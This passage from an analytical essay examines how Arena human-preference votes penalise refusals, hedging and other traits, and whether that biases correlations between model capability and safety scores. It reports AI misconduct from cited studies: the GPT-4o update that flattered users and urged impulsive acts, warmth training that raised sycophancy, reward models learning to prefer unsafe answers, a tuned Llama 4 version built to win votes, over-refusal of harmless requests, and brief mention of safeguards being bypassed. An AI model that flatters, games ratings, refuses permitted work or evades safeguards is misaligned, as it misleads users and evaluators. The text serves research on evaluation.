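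The claim about safety scores does not hold for some tests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested safety training in which the example answers leave out the statement of refusal. Models trained this way refused fewer harmless requests and showed no consistent loss of safety on four sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. These safety tests hardly measure over-refusal, so votes against it would not create much circularity in them.

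Models must also differ in how often they refuse, because otherwise the circular term is zero. They seem to, and for reasons other than ability. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that a model's size had no effect on how often it refused the study's prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was the most likely to refuse outright, and OLMo 7B was the most likely to comply. The chat models in *RSI Arena* also differed widely in over-refusal, although they shared a base model.

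Differences in over-refusal may be shrinking among the leading models. In June 2026, Anthropic compared five recent Claude models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model), and each refused less than 0.5% of benign requests. If other developers' models are similar, over-refusal can't bias a comparison of current leading models by much. A study that also includes older or smaller models is more exposed to this bias.

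If all three claims hold, the correlation is biased in a known direction. The size of the bias depends on a, d and how much the models vary, so the argument alone isn't enough to conclude that a published correlation would change much.

### Usefulness and ability

A good reason to reject the idea that refusals contaminate the rating is that an assistant that refuses harmless requests is less useful. Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer and gets a warning about violence has received a bad answer, and a vote against it is correct. On this view, voters are measuring what matters about a model, including its judgement about when to help. A capability score that ignored unhelpful refusals would overrate a knowledgeable model that refuses harmless requests.

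Usefulness as delivered is what a person gets from the system with its refusals and filters in place, whereas ability is what the underlying model can do. In the worked example, the rating C + aT perfectly measures usefulness as voters see it, and the true correlation between that usefulness and safety is 0.09. The mistake is to present 0.09 as the correlation between ability and safety, which is 0.40.

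*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the results of independent tests of Claude Fable 5 by the testing firm Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter blocked. When Vals counted every refusal as a failure, Fable scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th, though its knowledge of science was the same. Neither score measures Fable's ability alone, since the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second counts blocked questions as wrong. Refusals can affect scores even on a test with fixed correct answers, so dropping human votes does not solve the problem by itself.

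Developers and testers already separate a model's underlying capability from what its users receive. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 to report "the model's underlying capabilities" and Fable 5 to match what the public gets. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the more important question is how much of a model's capability its users receive. That is surely right for a company choosing an assistant.

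Questions about whether AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable are usually about what models can do. A model that refuses a request may still have the ability to fulfill it, and other people may be able to bring that ability out. Yoon and colleagues got fuller answers from their models by removing one direction from the weights, which suggests that the original models had information they left out of their answers. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for single questions within a few hours of getting access.

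Developers can also change how often a model refuses without changing how capable it is. *Refuse without Refusal* found no consistent change on six tests of general capability when its training method reduced refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions says that a retuned filter blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Because adjusting a filter can change the correlation, the correlation is a poor basis for predicting how safe more capable models will be.

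The objection is still partly right, because some refusals of harmless requests happen when the model misreads the question. A voter who penalises such a refusal is measuring capability, so adjusting the rating to remove the effect of all refusals would also remove some real information. No published test cleanly separates refusals caused by misunderstanding from those caused by caution. A researcher can avoid the problem by claiming only that the assistants people prefer are safer or less safe than others. That claim is weaker than one about capability, and if the safety test credits refusals, part of it follows from how people vote on them.

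## How much voters penalise refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found that ethical refusals won 8% of their battles on Arena, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. But models refuse only a few percent of requests, so the effect on a rating is modest. Pasch's figures imply that a model's rating falls by about 2.4 points for each percentage point increase in its rate of ethical refusals.

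### Finding the refusals

Pasch started from 57,477 public Arena battles between models from 2023 and early 2024, and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor wrote a single prompt, so that follow-up questions couldn't affect the vote.

A random sample of Arena answers would have contained few refusals to learn from, so Pasch searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI model". The search found about 6,700 battles, and Pasch labelled both answers in 1,750 of them by hand. An answer counts as a refusal if it doesn't do what the visitor asked, even if it explains why or offers something else. A refusal that cites both ethics and a lack of ability counts as ethical. Answers that add a warning but still do the task are classed separately as disclaimers.

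Pasch used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, and then ran it on all of the nearly 100,000 answers. Its classifications matched Pasch's labels for 88% of the labelled answers not used in training. GPT-4 Turbo, using the same categories, matched the hand labels less well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Pasch reread 50 of the disagreements and upheld the original label in 49, though this would be more convincing if someone else had reread them. The classifier's errors probably make the penalty look a little smaller than it is, because they mix ordinary answers in with the refusals.

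### How often refusals lose

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score, with a tie as half a win | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% | – |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% | 13% |

Refusals tie more often than ordinary answers, probably because the other model often refuses the same request. An ethical refusal wins one battle in 25 against an ordinary answer.

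Voters penalise a refusal less when the model says it lacks the ability or information than when it refuses on ethical grounds. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the person asking, whereas being unable to look up today's gold price is just a limitation. This is a guess, because the votes come without reasons.

Technical refusals still lose far more often than they win, which matters for safety scores that reward a model for admitting ignorance. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond to such refusals, found that users may prefer a wrong answer to none. Declining some questions also did not make users regard a system's definite answers as more accurate. The study warns that training models to satisfy users could therefore push them towards answering incorrectly.

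### Rating points per refusal

Ordinary answers have a raw win rate 23 percentage points higher than ethical refusals, counting ties as half a win. This gap understates the penalty because refusals are often compared with other refusals. Pasch also fitted linear regressions that control for the competing models, the opponent's type of answer, the length of each answer, and how closely each answer matches the prompt. In these regressions, replacing an ordinary answer with an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing by 32.0 points.

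A model's score in a battle is its chance of winning plus half its chance of a tie. Since the three outcomes add up to 1, the score equals

½ (1 + chance of winning − chance of losing)

so an ethical refusal changes it by ½ (−0.375 − 0.320), or about −0.35. If a model refuses in one more battle out of every hundred, its overall win rate falls by 0.35 percentage points. Near an even match, a percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points, which gives a loss of 2.4 points. The same calculation for technical refusals, with coefficients of −0.214 and +0.162, gives 1.3 points.

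Refusals also lose votes for being short, and the regressions count this loss as an effect of length. If a refusal is one standard deviation shorter than the answer it replaces, the total loss grows from 2.4 to about 2.9 points.

An average model in Pasch's data, with ethical refusals in 2.66% of its answers, would score about 6 points lower than one that never refused. A model that refused 5% of requests would score about 12 points lower. The earlier example of a filter that acts in 5% of battles gave a larger drop, 17 points, because every refusal in it counted as a lost battle.

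We can use these numbers to estimate the likely size of the circular term. Suppose the rate of ethical refusals has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across models, a high estimate given the average of 2.66%. An increase of one standard deviation then lowers a model's rating by about 7 points. In a sample that runs from small, old models to the best current ones, differences in capability might give the ratings a standard deviation of 100 points. The voters' reaction, a in the earlier equations, is then about −0.07 instead of the −0.5 in the worked example. With the other numbers unchanged, the correlation between rating and safety falls from 0.40 to 0.36, a change too small to detect with 12 or even 50 models.

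If capability spreads the ratings of close rivals by only 15 points, but their refusal rates still differ as much, a is about −0.5 and the correlation falls to 0.10. Today's leading models may not differ that much in how often they refuse. Rates of over-refusal among the recent Claude models mentioned earlier differ by less than half a percentage point, which is worth only about one rating point.

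### Most of the refused prompts looked harmless

OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for violence, hate, illegal activity and similar content, left unflagged 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were jokes, ambiguous requests or questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so not all of these refusals were mistakes.

Voters punished refusals of flagged prompts somewhat less. These refusals won 11% of their battles and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts. Refusals won 15% to 17% of the time when the tool flagged hate or illegal activity, but only 5% when it flagged sexual or violent content. Some of these categories are very small, with 41 refusals for hate and 42 for sexual content. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see the reason for it. That is plausible,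 but it is also more likely that both models refuse when a prompt is flagged, which would turn losses into ties even if voters disliked the refusals just as much.

Refusals of flagged prompts make up only 0.8% of all answers in the data. Even at the full rate of 2.4 points, they lower the average model's rating by no more than about 2 points, while refusals of unflagged prompts lower it by about 4.5. A safety test made up of plainly harmful requests therefore overlaps with only the smaller part of the rating penalty, and a test that penalises over-refusal overlaps with more of it.

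### Newer votes, without a list of traits

Pasch had to decide in advance what to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an algorithm to find differences between answers, then tested which differences predict votes. They applied this method to two later releases of Arena votes, covering models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to six other collections of human preferences.

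Their method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from a few building blocks called features. It has 32 features but may use only about four per pair. This limit encourages each feature to represent a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as headings and bullet points in one answer and plain paragraphs in the other.

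Each feature is at first only a number, so the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked it to describe how the two answers differed. GPT-5 mini then used the description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers dropped the feature if these labels did not significantly match its values. They then fitted a logistic regression to see how well each remaining feature predicts the vote when the two answers are equally long.

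Of the 22 features that survived on Arena, seven significantly predicted votes. The strongest was "refuses user's request", with an effect of −31%, meaning that the answer with more of this feature wins roughly 35% of decisive votes and the other answer wins 65%. This penalty is much milder than Pasch's, probably because the feature is broader than outright refusal. It is active in 16% of pairs, but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. Many of the pairs where the feature is active without an explicit refusal presumably contain partial or evasive answers, which lose fewer votes.

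Voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual or intimate content (−14%), and this effect did not change when the researchers excluded every pair with an explicit refusal. Some votes against refusals may therefore be votes for the content the other model supplied.

Other groups of people judge refusals differently. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic gathered in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing were less preferred (−14%). In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-focused collection, fulfilling a harmful request had an effect of −34%. The refusal penalty therefore reflects Arena's visitors and what they ask for. A preference rating built from other people's votes could have a smaller penalty for refusing, or even a bonus.

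### What happens when the votes are reversed

Movva and colleagues regard many of the votes against refusals as unsafe. To test how these votes affect ratings, they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then recomputed the ratings of 30 models. Sixteen ratings changed by 50 points or more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high ratings tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often.

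These shifts overstate how much refusals had distorted the ratings. Suppose a model refuses in 100 battles and loses them all. If voters had judged only ability, it might have won 50. Swapping the votes gives it 100 wins, which removes the penalty and adds a bonus of the same size. The adjusted ratings are therefore biased towards models that refuse, and comparing them with a safety test that credits refusals would make capable models look safer than they are.

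Counting the disputed votes as ties would come closer to removing the penalty. It would move the ratings roughly half as far, or about 56 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even 56 points is a lot compared with the 2.4 points a rating loses for each percentage point of refusals. This is partly because turning a loss into a win changes the result by a whole win, while an ethical refusal in Pasch's data reduces it by about a third of a win on average. Each percentage point of swapped battles therefore moves a rating by 7 points. At that rate, a gain of 112 points means the swaps affected about 16% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's battles, or somewhat fewer if its rivals' ratings were falling at the same time.

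A share that high is unlikely on the full range of Arena prompts, but Movva and colleagues had removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding. Models rarely refuse those on ethical grounds, so refusals make up a larger share of responses to the remaining prompts. The broader definition of refusal raises the share further, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have refused more than most models.

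The recalculation also seems to have used few votes per model. Moving a rating by 50 points takes a change of about 7 percentage points in win rate. Swapping 1,000 votes changes 2,000 results, one for each model in a pair, which could move 16 models by 50 points only if they had no more than about 28,000 results between them, or fewer than 2,000 each. This rough calculation suggests that the swapped votes affected the ratings far more than they would on the public leaderboard. For a study that uses leaderboard ratings, the 2.4 points are a better guide than the 112.

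The four examples of strongly disfavoured refusals that the researchers print are all responses to requests for fiction, including a script full of crude bodily humour and an interview that hints at cannibalism. Readers would disagree about whether these refusals were responsible or prudish, so it is unclear whether the original votes were wrong. Swapping the votes treats the refusal as the better response in every case.

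### Which models refuse

The bias also depends on whether strong or weak models do most of the refusing. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to model how visitors choose between entering a safe or a risky prompt, and how they choose the best answer when either model might refuse. They found that proprietary models give better answers than open ones but also refuse more.

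Weaker open models can therefore compete on risky prompts, where answering is often enough to win. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that strict moderation by the leading companies reduces market concentration and that a uniform policy for all models could increase it. The same finding means that the Arena score, when used as a measure of capability, understates the lead of proprietary models.

A positive correlation between capability and readiness to refuse also makes the circular term larger. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the covariance between the trait and the safety score from 0.6 to 0.8, so the bias grows by a third.

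This appears to conflict with the finding by Movva and colleagues that newer, higher-rated models seem to refuse less. Both can be true, since one comparison is between proprietary and open models and the other is mostly between new and old ones. A high rating also comes partly from not refusing, so models that refuse less will tend to rank higher. Which pattern dominates depends on the models in a study, and a researcher would have to measure their refusal rates to find out.

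### The wording of a refusal

How many votes a model loses by refusing depends on how it refuses, as well as how often. Pasch found that ethical refusals were 9 percentage points more likely to win when they were one standard deviation longer, and 1.6 points more likely to win when they matched the prompt's subject one standard deviation more closely. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

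Longer refusals may do better because they explain more, or because models write more when a request is borderline. An experiment can separate these causes. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States and had each of them rate eight exchanges with a chatbot. The requests were neutral in themselves, such as asking for some classic jokes, but participants were given a motive to adopt for each one. For the jokes, the motive was either to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find material that could be used against certain groups.

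GPT-4o wrote five answers to each request in advance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, a vague answer that stays on topic but gives no usable details (which the researchers call partial compliance), and a full answer.

Participants preferred full answers, whether their assigned motive was innocent or malicious. All other responses lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, but partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a flat refusal. Ratings depended most on whether the answer matched what participants had expected, and motive explained almost none of the variation. Participants were even more negative when the chatbot correctly refused a malicious request than when it refused an innocent one.

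People paid to play a role may react less strongly to a refusal than visitors whose own question goes unanswered, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in character. Still, both the experiment and the Arena votes suggest that people want an answer and dislike flat refusals most.

Two models that decline the same requests can therefore lose different numbers of votes. A model that partially complies, answering a dangerous question with harmless generalities, may keep most of its votes and still pass a safety test that checks for usable instructions. Its safety then lowers its rating only slightly and creates little circularity. However, most of the nine models the researchers tested did not behave this way, and partial compliance was less common than the other ways of declining.

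### A dataset in which refusals hardly matter

Oprea and Bâra (2026) seem to contradict all of this in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They found refusals in about 72% to 73% of preferred answers and in almost exactly the same share of rejected ones, and concluded that refusing is not a strong factor in human preference. They also tested how well a model could tell preferred from rejected answers, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a refusal indicator to the text raised the score only from 0.74 to 0.76, while a measure of toxicity raised it to 0.80.

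The data, however, come from HH-RLHF, not Arena votes. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF annotators favoured refusing violent or illegal requests but disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly. If both kinds of response count as refusals, the effects can largely cancel out.

A refusal rate above 70% is also hard to believe for a collection that includes much everyday conversation. In the same data, Movva and colleagues found a feature for answers that give apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of substance, and it was active in only 26% of pairs. The indicator that Oprea and Bâra used probably reacts to common phrases that also occur in ordinary answers. An indicator that fires on most answers in both groups is unlikely to separate them, so the result is weak evidence about real refusals and even weaker evidence about Arena.

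### Training on the votes

Companies can use preference votes to train models as well as to rate them, and this training builds voters' dislike of refusals into the product. The usual first step is to train a reward model, which learns to predict which answer people will prefer and then scores a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained.

Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best answer to a prompt. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After the researchers swapped the votes in up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Its results on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

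Reversing the votes is easier to defend for training than for ratings, because someone training a chatbot wants it to refuse harmful requests and can reasonably teach a preference that the voters did not have. In the experiment, a small set of votes accounted for much of the damage. Movva and colleagues see this as an explanation for Ivison and colleagues' 2024 finding that training on Arena data made models less safe. But a reward model only ranks answers, so the effect on a finished chatbot could be smaller or larger.

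The second stage of *RSI Arena*, in which AI agents retrained their chat models using people's votes, comes closer to a test with finished chatbots. Each agent had between 213 and 276 battles to learn from. Huang and colleagues report that the agents changed their training data and prompts in response to unnecessary refusals, among other faults. The instructions did not mention safety.

Help with harmful requests rose for the MiniMax-trained model but fell for the models trained by DeepSeek, Gemini 3.8 Flash (from 43.6 to 36.2 on StrongREJECT) and Muse Spark 1.3 (from 31.4 to 24.3), so votes did not simply push models to comply with everything. DeepSeek's model became less helpful with harmful requests even though its agent had written a system prompt telling it never to refuse a harmless one. An agent can therefore act on complaints about over-refusal without increasing harmful help.

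Scores on other safety tests moved in different directions, sometimes for the same model. The DeepSeek-trained model's risk score on FORTRESS got worse by more than 5 points, while the scores of the models trained by GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 improved by more than 5. The MiniMax-trained model gained the most on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie, rising from 63.0 to 79.3.

None of these changes can be attributed to the votes alone, because the agents also had three more days and more computing time. Every agent received votes, so there was no control group with the same extra time to show how much of the change in safety came from the voters.

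## Tone and hedging in the votes

Most answers on Arena do what the visitor asked, and voters then choose partly by how the answers sound. A caveat loses a model far fewer votes than a refusal does, but a model's manner can affect every answer it gives.

### Five traits and their signs

Besides hedging, four traits matter here. Confidence is how firmly an answer states its claims. Warmth is friendliness and empathy, and informality covers slang, jokes and emojis. Flattery means praising users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. Researchers call a strong tendency toward flattery sycophancy.

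These traits often occur together, but they affect safety scores in different ways. An honesty test may credit a model for admitting it is unsure and mark it down for confidently stating a falsehood. The judge in *CogManip* treated extra empathy as possible manipulation. Sycophancy tests penalise agreement with a user's mistake. Few safety tests score informality, although a toxicity filter might flag a crude joke.

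| Trait | Effect on votes | Effect on safety score | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Negative (measured) | Positive if the test credits caution (inferred) | Capable models look less safe |
| Confidence | Slightly negative for an assertive tone (measured), probably positive for guessing instead of hedging (inferred) | Negative on tests of honesty (inferred) | Either direction |
| Warmth | Slightly positive (measured) | Negative on truthfulness, none on refusing harmful requests (measured) | Capable models look less safe, or no bias |
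| Informality | Positive on Arena (measured) | Little or none (inferred) | Little or none |
| Flattery | Positive (inferred) | Negative on tests of sycophancy (inferred) | Capable models look less safe |

The last column is an inference from the signs of the two effects.

### Disclaimers cost less than refusals

Pasch's classifier also separated ethical disclaimers from technical ones. In an ethical disclaimer, a model might write that it doesn't encourage gambling and then give the betting formula. In a technical one, it might write that it can't know Real Madrid's line-up and then suggest a likely one.

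Ethical disclaimers won 38% of their battles, slightly more than the 36% for ordinary answers. This may not reflect approval, because, as Pasch points out, the other model in these battles may have refused outright. Against ordinary answers, ethical disclaimers won only 27%. Technical disclaimers won 30% overall and 25% against ordinary answers.

Pasch's regressions give similar penalties for ethical and technical disclaimers. An ethical disclaimer lowers the chance of winning by 7.3 percentage points and raises the chance of losing by 11.3. For a technical disclaimer, the figures are 9.8 and 10.6. By the same conversion as for refusals, each additional percentage point of answers with a disclaimer lowers a model's rating by about 0.7 points, compared with 2.4 for ethical refusals. Technical disclaimers appeared in 5.7% of answers, so they lower the average model's rating by about 4 points.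 The figure for ethical disclaimers is less certain, because only about 100 of the hand-labelled answers contained one.

Caoui (2025) measures hedging more broadly in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, an economic study of Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. A language model labelled each answer as tentative, neutral or assertive, and about 15% were tentative. Caoui estimated how much each label affected the vote, alongside length, formatting and other features. The analysis includes a separate term for each model, so the result doesn't simply reflect weak models hedging more.

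Caoui found that tentative answers did worse than neutral ones, with a coefficient of −0.215 on the logarithmic scale that the Bradley-Terry model also uses. Multiplying by 174 converts this to rating points, so a model that was tentative in every answer would rate about 37 points lower than one that was always neutral. Pasch's estimates imply a loss of 65 to 70 points for a disclaimer in every answer. Caoui's tentative label also covers replies such as "I don't know", so part of the penalty may be for technical refusals.

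Few models hedge that much. Caoui estimates that a model that was tentative in 25% of its answers instead of 15% would lose about 4 points. That is too little to distort a comparison between models of very different ability. In the earlier example, a weak model that adds caveats to everything loses a full standard deviation, or 100 points in a broad sample. A loss of 37 to 70 points is more realistic but would still make such a model an outlier.

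### Confident answers with errors

Voters dislike hedging, but they don't favor an assertive tone either. In Caoui's estimates, assertive answers also did slightly worse than neutral ones, by the equivalent of 8 points. The "assertive" label mainly captures directive language such as "You should do X", so voters may prefer being informed to being told what to do.

False claims stated without any sign of doubt matter more for safety. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) tested whether people notice them. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, adding factual errors or language mistakes to some answers and shortening others, and corrected the results by hand. Then 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives some of the Elo ratings.

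| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. The answers with major errors would still win about 41% of the crowd's votes against a correct answer of the same length, compared with 17% of the experts' votes. Some errors could be spotted without expertise, such as the recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day in an answer about coping with stress.

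The expert ratings are rough because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. The crowd workers were paid to judge answers to other people's questions, so they had less reason to care about the facts than Arena's visitors do. Arena voters agreed with experts much more often, and Caoui found that, for every kind of prompt, they favour models that score better on knowledge benchmarks.

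Arena voters therefore do reward knowledge, but they probably penalize fluent falsehoods less than they should. A model can avoid the penalty for hedging by guessing when it is unsure, and voters will miss some of its wrong guesses. The same habit would lower its score on a test of honesty. If strong models guess less often than weak ones, the ratings understate their lead.

### Other audiences want a different tone

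Voters elsewhere don't share all of Arena voters' tastes. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 random pairs of answers from each of five human preference datasets. They used GPT-5 mini to label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then estimated the trait's effect on votes.

Besides Arena and HH-RLHF, the comparison covered Reddit comments and two collections, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators discussed their values with chatbots. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but informality hurt answers in PRISM, where it had a larger effect than any other trait. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users also liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

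Attitudes to uncertainty also varied between collections. In features learned separately for each collection, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question had an effect of −14% in HH-RLHF, while giving a definitive, unqualified answer had an effect of +8% on Reddit. PRISM's annotators disliked answers that asserted definite opinions (−8%), but disliked refusals to give any opinion more (−14%).

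Some of these differences may come from the questions people asked. PRISM encouraged conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to be badly received. But Caoui found that, within Arena, preferences about tone vary more between users than between prompts. For positive tone, the estimated spread implies that about 45% of users would prefer a neutral answer, even though the average user slightly favours a positive one.

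A rating built from another group's votes could therefore have a different bias, or even an opposite one. The bias in Arena's own ratings could also change if its audience changes.

### Warm models make more mistakes

In Caoui's estimates, a positive tone, such as calling the question insightful, adds the equivalent of only about 9 rating points compared with a neutral tone, while a negative tone subtracts about 59. The positive-tone label covers both friendliness and praise, so it doesn't separate warmth from flattery.

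The effect on safety is clearer because of an experiment first released in 2025. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They trained five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version.

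The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

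Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone didn't cause the warm models' worse results. Warm answers were shorter, but the gap was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The warm training answers included validating language, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of being friendly from the effect of agreeing with people.

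The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but Llama 8B did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warmth can therefore create circularity when the safety score measures truthfulness or sycophancy, but probably not when it measures only refusals of harmful requests. If warmth wins votes but doesn't affect the safety score, it only adds noise to the rating.

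### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its safety concerns.

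OpenAI traced ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness to several training changes that worked badly together. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that one change was to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the main reward signal and undermined earlier safeguards against such agreeableness. ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger.

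The company did not test specifically for sycophancy before the release. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. But the company had run A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, and it went ahead because the results were positive.

This is the best evidence that people reward flattery when they judge an answer on the spot, though OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. It also suggests that this preference may not last, because users were complaining about the model within days. An Arena vote is more like the thumbs-up than the later complaints. It usually follows a single exchange with an unnamed model, so voters have little chance to notice that the model praises everything.

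### Llama 4 Maverick

Earlier that month, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417. The launch statement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*), which was a different model from the one people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

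TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI models, compared answers from the two versions. Its scores are close to 1 when the Arena version almost always shows more of a trait, and close to −1 when it almost always shows less. The Arena version was more enthusiastic (0.95), friendlier (0.92) and more empathetic (0.84), and it complimented the user's question more (0.92). It was wordier (0.97) and less formal (−0.37 for formal language). Refusals (−0.02) and admissions of uncertainty (−0.03) hardly differed, although refusals may be too rare on ordinary prompts for a large difference to appear.

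The two versions would probably get similar scores on a test of refusing harmful requests, despite their very different ratings. On a test of sycophancy, the higher-rated version might look less safe.

The higher rating can't be attributed to tone alone. The Arena version also wrote longer answers with more formatting, and Meta may have improved it in other ways. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions favours those that scored well by chance as well as those that voters liked. In Caoui's estimates, which hold measured features of style constant, the Arena version still ranks above the released one, but below Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model.

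### Intelligence and style

Arena voters still care a good deal about ability. Caoui summarises ability with an intelligence index from 0 to 100, the average of a model's results on seven benchmarks. A 10-point rise in the index is worth about 59 rating points, more than six times as much as a positive tone in every answer.

Caoui also estimated how much a year of new models raised consumer surplus, the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Between July 2024 and July 2025, it rose by 38% if people pick the best model for each question, and by 54% if they stay with one company.

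To find the source of the gain, Caoui gave the 2025 models the average writing style of the 2024 models and recalculated. Greater intelligence, meaning better benchmark scores, reasoning and memory for long texts, accounted for 61% of the gain in the first case and 58% in the second, and style accounted for the rest. Intelligence mattered most for coding, at 71% of the gain when people pick the best model each time, and least for practical advice, at 56%.

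These shares are based on the mix of questions that people ask ChatGPT. Coding and mathematics make up 21% of English-language battles on Arena, more than twice their share on ChatGPT, so intelligence should count for somewhat more in Arena's ratings. Caoui also counts length as style, although a longer answer may be better because it is more complete.

Tone seems to explain very little of the style share. Between the two periods, positive answers rose from 12% to 18% of the total and tentative answers fell from 16% to 14%. At the values given above, each change is worth less than one rating point. Most of the style share must therefore come from length and formatting, which few safety tests score directly.

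This applies only to tone as Caoui measured it, with three labels for sentiment and three for hedging. The labels don't cover humour or empathy. If voters like a model for personality traits such as these, Caoui's method counts the advantage as part of the model's general quality, where it is hard to distinguish from ability.

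## What style control removes and what it leaves

Style control adjusts Arena's ratings for the length and formatting of answers, but it has no term for refusing or hedging. Refusals are usually short and plain, so the adjustment probably restores some of the rating a model loses by refusing, but most of the penalty remains.

### How the adjustment works

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models. Style control adds visible differences between the two answers as predictors. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post that introduced the method, uses four features: the answer's length in tokens (words or word fragments) and how many headers, bold passages and lists it contains.

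For each vote and each feature, the method computes

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS then normalises the results so that the four features are comparable. If z₁ to z₄ are the normalised differences and a and b are the strengths of the two models, the formula becomes

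P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − c₁z₁ − c₂z₂ − c₃z₃ − c₄z₄))

Style control estimates the models' strengths and the four style coefficients together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Each coefficient is the same for all models. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models only by their strengths, which predict which model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

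LMSYS published these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
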